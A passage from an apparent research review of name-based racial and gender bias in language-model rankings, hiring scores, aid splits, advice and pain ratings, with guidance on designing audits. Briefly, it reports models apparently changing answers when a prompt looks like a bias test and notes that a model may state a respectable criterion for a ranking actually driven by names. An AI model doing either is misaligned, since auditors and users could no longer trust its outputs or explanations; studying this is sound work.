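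The table also shows how easy it is to overestimate recognition. When given a list of possible answers, the models labeled 74% of the sets in the last row as fairness tests, although those sets contained no racial contrast. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that answer for 96% of single applications. Including "fairness" on the list apparently suggested that answer. The answers in the models' own words are more believable, but a simple keyword rule scored them, and nobody has checked its accuracy. A model may also identify a request's purpose only when asked about it, not while answering the request.

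The evidence for learned responses mainly concerns gender. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open models to continue sentences about people with features such as a moustache or long hair. They compared plain wording with wording that mentioned gender or gave an explicit instruction. When the prompt looked more like a gender-bias test, the models moved from "he" towards "they". One prompt asked specifically for a "gendered pronoun", so "they" is an odd answer to it and suggests a habit learned from discussions of bias. Gao and Kreiss do not claim that the models enter a distinct "testing mode" internally.

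Equal treatment seems enough to explain most of the equal splits, though learned habits may make them more uniform. One could test this by labelling four identical requests with serial numbers instead of names. If the models still split the money equally, race isn't needed to explain the splits. If they split it equally only among names, training about fairness would be the more likely cause.

Equal answers can hide a preference. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, studied decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. One of them, Jev, declined to pick a group in 99.5% of questions that gave too little information, but the probability it gave the other answers still leaned towards stereotypes. Asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, Jev put 64% on "can't answer", 36%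 on the judge and nothing on the cook.

Marcuzzi and colleagues found much the same in chat models. Offering a neutral option reduced the number of definite choices, but the remaining choices were still heavily skewed. A model that correctly answers "no basis for choosing" nine times out of ten may still follow a stereotype the tenth time.

### Six ways to judge a résumé

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six forms of answer from four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. The models gave a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four.

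The researchers first tested whether each form of the question could detect a change that should matter, by removing three required qualifications from a résumé. The table shows in how many of the 14 jobs a model then judged the résumé less favorably.

| Model | Yes or no | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
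| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

In 12 of the 14 jobs, Nemotron was as willing to shortlist the candidate without three required qualifications as the original one, although it gave the weakened candidate lower scores in all 14. If removing those qualifications doesn't change a yes, changing the name is very unlikely to. A yes-or-no audit may therefore find no bias because the question is too coarse. Even a precise-looking gap, such as the −0.2 percentage points that Vohra and Ravikiran found for Black names in hiring decisions, is weak evidence about preferences too small to change the decision.

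When comparing two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron and DeepSeek usually failed to choose it when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested favoured the first position instead, so an auditor can't measure position bias in one set of models and use that to correct the results of another.

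Roy and colleagues also changed the names, but only when asking for scores. With American names from five groups, 29 comparisons showed significant differences, all in Nemotron. It gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Surnames linked with disadvantaged castes in India made no significant difference in any of the four models. The researchers didn't repeat the name test with pairs or rankings, so it's unknown whether names would affect the other three models' choices.

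The answer format that makes a model most accurate also differs from model to model. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares formats on ambiguous questions where the correct answer is that one can't tell. When the models wrote freely instead of choosing from options, Llama 8B's accuracy rose from 50.1% to 80.8%, but Gemma 12B's fell from 79% to 66.3%.

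### What a sound audit of unstated criteria needs

An audit of requests such as "rank these people by friendliness" has to measure separately how often the model ranks people without any basis and whose names it puts first when it does. A single combined score lets frequent refusals hide a strong preference, as happened with Jev. Auditors should therefore test the same names in an ordinary request that leaves room for refusal, a ranking that permits ties, and a forced choice. Ratings of one person at a time are worth adding because they can show the opposite preference. Where a developer makes the model's output probabilities available, they show preferences that the final answers don't.

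Telling the model to break ties at random does not work as well as allowing a neutral answer. When Marcuzzi and colleagues gave that instruction, choices were still far from evenly split. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often chose the activities that matched preferences they had stated elsewhere.

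Every pair should appear in both orders, and every name in every position of a longer list. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that swapping two options changed between 0% and 72.6% of a model's choices, depending on the model and topic.

Hiding the racial contrast from the model is harder when it sees only names than when it sees résumés. Lukk hid the contrast by varying the requests, but when a model is asked to rank names by friendliness, adding facts about the people would give it a criterion and change the question. An auditor could instead use longer lists of names that differ in age, origin and popularity as well as race, so that no single contrast stands out. The auditor would then have to separate the effects of these differences, as Bhetwal and colleagues tried to do with their regression.

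The audit also needs a baseline for chance. The simplest is the gap between two arbitrary halves of the names from a single racial group. If the gap between Black and White names is about the same size, the audit hasn't found racial bias. Reporting the direction of each gap as well as its size would avoid the ambiguity in Lukk's $121 figure.

Detecting a small preference takes many independent choices. For an 80% chance of detecting it, an auditor needs about 1,200 forced choices if one name wins 54% of the time, and about 19,600 if it wins 51%. Repeating the question with the same two names doesn't meet this requirement, because it measures a preference between those names rather than between the groups. The auditor should also decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then add an artificial gap of that size to the data to check that the analysis finds it.

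A mistake in assigning names to applications can look like an effect of the question's wording. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their rating prompt, Black names appeared to lose 0.32 points, but their schedule had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications in that part of the test. With the applications balanced, the difference was 0.01. They recommend rechecking the balance in every subset of the data, using several forms of question, and including a planted disparity.

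Törnberg found opposite biases for Black names on warmth and sociability. An audit should therefore also test the possible meanings of "friendliest" in a request separately, because averaging over them could hide both biases.

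## What changes when the criterion is stated

A user who wants the friendliest person on a list could say whether that means the warmest or the most outgoing. Whether this would make the ranking fairer depends on why names affect it. The model may rely on names only because it has no standard to apply, in which case the vague request causes the skew. Or names may influence the model just as much in every request, and a vague one only makes that influence easier to see.

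The gap can shrink when the user adds detail even if a name's advantage stays the same, as the earlier equation for a choice shows. Suppose one name always has an advantage of 0.2 in log-odds over another. If two people are otherwise equal, swapping their names raises the chance of winning from 45% to 55% for the person who gets the favoured name. If that person also has better qualifications, worth 2 in log-odds, the same swap raises the chance from 86% to 90%. If the qualifications are worth 4, it raises the chance from 97.8% to 98.5%. The gap has fallen from 10 percentage points to less than 1, but it would return with the next pair of evenly matched candidates.

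What the user adds also matters. A vague request can lack a criterion, facts about the options, or both. "Sort these eight people by friendliness" lacks both. Adding "I mean warmth" supplies a criterion but tells the model nothing about Emily, Jamal or anyone else on the list. Most of the relevant experiments add facts, or change the criterion together with something else.

### Adding facts to a request for advice

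In *What's in a Name?* (2025, first posted in 2024), Salinas, Haim and Nyarko tested how the effect of names on a model's advice changes with the amount of information in the prompt. The models they tested all came out in 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current models.

They wrote 14 requests for advice, such as how much to offer for a car or what salary to offer a new lawyer. Each had three versions. The first gave a name and few or no details, the second added a description, and the third also added a number. They ran each of the 42 resulting prompt templates 100 times with each of 40 names, collecting 168,000 answers from GPT-4. The table shows some of the averages, with Black-associated names before the slash and White-associated names after it.

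| Request | Few or no details | Description | Description and number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening offer for a bicycle | $74 / $154 | $338 / $342 | $394 / $394 |
| Opening offer for a car | $16,410 / $18,718 | $8,175 / $8,199 | $12,315 / $12,461 |
| Opening offer for a house | $351,640 / $348,488 | $275,710 / $302,528 | $449,412 / $449,675 |
| Chance of winning a chess match | 50% / 50% | 83% / 81% | 76% / 76% |
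| Chance of winning a city council seat | 43% / 43% | 43% / 43% | 45% / 52% |
| Starting salary for a lawyer | $81,662 / $81,135 | $67,228 / $69,338 | $129,462 / $129,122 |

When the prompt gave only the name of the person selling a bicycle, GPT-4 suggested offering a White seller about twice as much as a Black one. Nearly all of that gap came from the offers to White men, which averaged $226, compared with $86 for Black men, $81 for White women and $61 for Black women. The racial gap fell to $4 when the prompt identified the bicycle as a 2021 Trek Verve 3, and disappeared when it gave a book value of $500.

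The number added to the prompt came close to giving the answer. GPT-4 offered about 79% of the stated value for the bicycle and about 90% for the house. In the chess prompt, one player was rated 1800 and the other 1600. The standard chess rating formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76, which is what GPT-4 answered for every group.

Adding a number may not reduce bias if the number doesn't settle the answer. The city council prompt gave the candidate's fundraising total, $300,000, but not the opponent's, and adding that total opened a seven-point gap in favour of White-associated names. Similar figures for candidates for mayor and senator opened a gap of at most one point, so the effect isn't consistent.

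Descriptions had even less predictable effects. GPT-4's offers for a house were similar when the prompt didn't describe the property, but differed by almost $27,000 when it did. Some answers included the assumption that the White seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot. The model used the name to fill in a missing fact, apparently because the description made that fact relevant. Salary offers for a lawyer were also nearly equal until the prompt included the lawyer's age and experience, which made offers $2,110 lower for Black-associated names.

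How much a name matters seems to depend on what else the model has to infer. The results don't fit a fixed influence that extra information merely hides. But the experiment tests the effect of facts, not of a stated criterion, because all three versions of a prompt ask for the same thing.

The newer GPT-4o repeated only part of the pattern. Without details, it offered $150 and $181 for the bicycle, a much smaller gap. Describing the house still left a gap of about $11,000, but the gap in the city council race disappeared.

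### Naming need or merit

The main prompts in *FairFund-Bench* used the term "funding priority" without defining it. For a subset of the aid requests, Lukk kept the facts the same and added a short definition in brackets. One version defined priority as need ("who would benefit most from receiving the funds") and another as merit ("who is most deserving of support").

Each model divided $10,000 among five people whose hardships had different causes. With the original wording, the median model gave $165 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people whose own choices had led to it. The difference rose to $280 when the prompt named need as the criterion and $381 when it named merit. Among people whose hardship followed from something stigmatised, such as drinking, those who had started to address the problem received $100 more than those who hadn't under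 the original wording. This difference rose to $433 when the criterion was need and $467 when it was merit.

The result for merit is unsurprising, since people often think that someone who caused their own hardship deserves less help. The result for need is odd because the models gave blame more weight, when applying the definition literally should have led them to give it less. Someone who lost a car by neglecting a repair needs the rent money as much as someone who lost it in an accident. Naming a criterion seems to have made the models more decisive without replacing their existing standard for who should get help.

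Lukk also tested a paraphrase that changed the wording but named no criterion. This is the right control, but Lukk reports no dollar figures for it, so some of the increase could come from the change in wording alone.

The test also doesn't show how a stated criterion affects racial bias, because Lukk does not break down the results for the new wordings by race or gender. Other researchers could do so using the responses Lukk has released. Sets where the requests differ in content would be most useful, because most models already split the money equally when only the names differed. However, the racial gaps were small in the first place, so a subset may be too small to detect a change.

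### When the criterion itself brings in race

Some stated criteria invite a model to consider race. For *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) wrote two advertisements for each of 20 jobs. One used inclusive language, such as "structured, bias-aware evaluation", and the other listed requirements such as "seamless cultural fit". Six small open models then rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The prompt stated the candidate's race and gave no other background.

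| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |

On average, the "cultural fit" wording removed most of an advantage for candidates who aren't White, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe these candidates' larger drops as a penalty. Black candidates scored 1.29 points above White ones with the inclusive wording and 0.09 points above them with the "cultural fit" wording. Mistral was the only model that scored minority candidates below White ones with the "cultural fit" wording, by 1.27 points.

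The scores are also partly judgements of the employer. The inclusive advertisements said that candidates from underrepresented backgrounds were welcome, and a human adviser might well recommend such a job more strongly to a Black job seeker without judging that person to be better qualified.

In a related test, the models played a job seeker and rated their own interest. The change to "cultural fit" wording lowered interest by 0.73 points when no race was stated, 0.68 when the job seeker was White, and 1.60 when the job seeker was Black. With no race stated, then, the models responded much as they did when playing a White job seeker. The models that judged street photographs had a similar Western default.

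Kitahara and Yamaguchi found a smaller effect for gender. The scores for women were 6.72 for jobs described with words like "competitive" and "decisive" and 7.53 for jobs described with words like "collaborative" and "supportive". The scores for men were 6.85 and 7.11. The job titles also differed, but the change for women was still 0.69 points when the researchers removed the titles.

The racial test kept the job title constant but changed the whole description, so it can't separate the effects of the criterion, the tone and the employer's apparent attitude to minorities. It also shows that an explicit criterion can still be vague, since "seamless cultural fit" has no clear requirements.

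### A clear question about a detailed case

Medical cases provide both a criterion and facts. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (November 2026) asked models to rate a patient's "true pain" from 0 to 10 and say whether to give an opioid. They wrote six cases and took 50 from Q-Pain, an older test written by a clinician. Each case described the patient's condition in some detail and either stated their race and sex or suggested them with a name. Their first study tested four small open models. The second tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

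In the second study, none of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the 50 Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points, and the intervals ruled out differences much larger than 0.25 points. Six differences were significant when the correction was applied only within a single model and test. All six favoured Black patients and appeared when the prompt stated the patient's race, not when it gave only a name.

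The results for opioid decisions are less certain. In nine of 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases, the data could not rule out a difference of ten percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid. With only six cases, the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 points.

The case explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the Q-Pain pain ratings, depending on the model and settings, which left little for a name to explain. In a pilot, where the prompt also gave the patient's own rating, such as 9 out of 10, the models copied that number in 61% to 100% of answers. Young and Matthews removed the patient's rating because a copied number can't reveal a bias. The same reasoning applies to the bicycle experiment by Salinas and colleagues, where GPT-4 may have made equal offers only because the prompt included the bicycle's book value.

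These results are good evidence that names have little effect on pain ratings in short, detailed cases. They can't show that the clear question or the detail explains the small effect, because there was no vague version for comparison. Most of the models were also newer than GPT-4, and their training may have made the difference.

A vague request lacks both a precise criterion and information about the people being ranked, and a direct test would vary the two separately. Researchers could ask the same models to rank people by "friendliness" or by something more precise, such as "how readily they talk to strangers", using each wording once with bare names and once with short, equally relevant descriptions. If the precise wording shrinks the gap between groups even for bare names, vagueness is part of the cause. If only the descriptions shrink it, the lack of information about the people matters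 more.

### What a model could do with a vague request

A model that receives a vague request can ask the user which criterion to use. This is worthwhile when the answer would change the result, as it did when Lukk named need or merit as the criterion. If the request lists only names, the model also has to ask for facts about the people. However, a program that sorts applications overnight may have nobody to ask.

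The model could instead state its chosen criterion and then answer. This can help reveal assumptions, as when GPT-4's remark about the White seller's neighbourhood exposed one that the suggested offer alone would have hidden. But stating a criterion doesn't remove the skew. ChatGPT's answer about the best country in the world listed several criteria and still named only high-income countries. A model may also state a respectable criterion for a ranking that was actually based on the names.

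Users who write their own criterion can test it before relying on it. Kitahara and Yamaguchi recommend testing each job advertisement by giving the model candidates who are identical except for their demographic group. If the results fail the four-fifths rule, the employer should revise the advertisement or send it to a person for review.

Allowing ties works well when the options are equal. Some models tie even when told not to. The ranking prompts in *FairFund-Bench* required a different rank for each request, yet models gave equal ranks in 6.8% of the sets that differed only in racially associated names and 13.6% of those that differed only in names signalling gender. Lukk first excluded these answers as invalid. Counting them as ties barely changed the penalty for Asian names, from 0.067 positions to 0.065, because most of the penalty came from sets where the requests differed and ties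 were rare. For the same reason, permission to tie won't help much when applicants differ slightly and a name decides their order.

Hiding names addresses that problem more directly. Rozado recommends removing race and gender from whatever the model reads, along with names that suggest them where possible. In Rozado's tests, deleting the gender label but keeping the names reduced the preference for women only slightly. Even without names, dialect or a line about memberships can still signal a group, and Salinas and colleagues point out that a chatbot may need a customer's name to be useful. Replacing the list of eight names with "Person 1" to "Person 8" would leave no way to rank them by friendliness, which makes it obvious that the original list contained no basis for a ranking either.

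Changing the order of the options addresses position bias but not bias from names. When the models Rozado tested chose between a man and a woman for something desirable, they picked whoever came first 57.2% of the time. Rozado therefore suggests averaging many answers, each with the candidates in a random order. If the names are still visible, averaging can magnify a small bias, as in the earlier pairwise example. A name that wins 54% of single comparisons will win the majority of 101 comparisons about 79% of the time. Averaging is safe only if the employer also hides the names or has checked that they make no difference.

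Finally, a model can decline to answer, which is best when a user asks it to rank strangers by friendliness from their names, but unhelpful when an employer asks for the "best" of three nurses and supplies their résumés. Models don't necessarily make this distinction. In the country rankings, ties and refusals were most common for insulting traits, although GPT-4o-mini had no better basis for deciding which country's people are "smarter" than for deciding which country's people are "lazier". No model in *FairFund-Bench* refused a request, even when the people differed only in name.

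Developers can build any of these responses into a model through the guidelines they write for people who supply example answers, or through hidden instructions added to each conversation. Rozado warns that both can carry unstated assumptions about what is fair. A sensible rule would have the model ask for a criterion, or state its own, when the user has supplied relevant facts but no criterion. If there are no relevant facts, the model should say so and not produce a ranking.

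### Can equal treatment work?

Rozado's proposals rest mainly on equal treatment, which means hiding race and gender from the model so it can't treat two otherwise identical people differently because of them. Rozado also wants organisations to keep monitoring results by group, in case other clues reintroduce the bias. An organisation that does both has to keep demographic records where the model can't see them.

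Anyone monitoring a system has to decide which differences between groups matter. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people the system selects, and precision is the share of selected people who are qualified. Contrary to what Rozado writes, an imperfect system can equalise both across groups that differ in how many of their members qualify, but doing so disadvantages some of the qualified people.

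| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 400 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 600 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 300 | 360 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 75 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 15% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 60% | 90% |

Both of Rozado's measures are equal across groups, yet a qualified person in group A is much less likely to be selected. An organisation that monitored only those two measures would miss this. For a quality like friendliness, the organisation couldn't calculate any of the three percentages and could only compare how often each group reaches the top of the list.

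Kerche and colleagues are more pessimistic about correcting the bias, which they trace to model design choices and historically uneven data. If they are right, hiding a name or a label does not remove the underlying causes. But developers can change design choices, so that part of the explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can correct the bias.

The two sides are partly discussing different requests. The models Rozado tested chose between people whose files contained relevant information, and they could still choose with the names removed. Kerche and colleagues asked which country has smarter people, a question that leaves nothing to compare once the countries' names are hidden. Masking names is therefore a realistic way to pursue equal treatment in job applications and loans, but it doesn't help with rankings of countries.

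Even for those rankings, a model's learned bias doesn't have to determine its answer. A model can associate Chad with low intelligence and still reply that the question has no factual basis. Kerche and colleagues could accept this but object that the association will affect other answers, where the model doesn't refuse and has no stated criterion to apply.

Both sides want outsiders to check what these systems do. The researchers behind the country study call for more transparency and independent scrutiny in the University of Oxford's announcement of the work. Salinas and colleagues want audits of the finished product as well as the underlying model, and the pain study gives a good reason to check both. A hosted copy of Google's Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer, a larger difference than any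 linked to the patient's identity.

Salinas and colleagues accept that some people may consider a particular difference between groups justified, but argue that such a difference should come from a deliberate decision that weighs its benefits and drawbacks. This standard applies whether or not all bias can be corrected. A model that chooses its own criterion for "best" without stating it fails the standard, even if the criterion is a good one.
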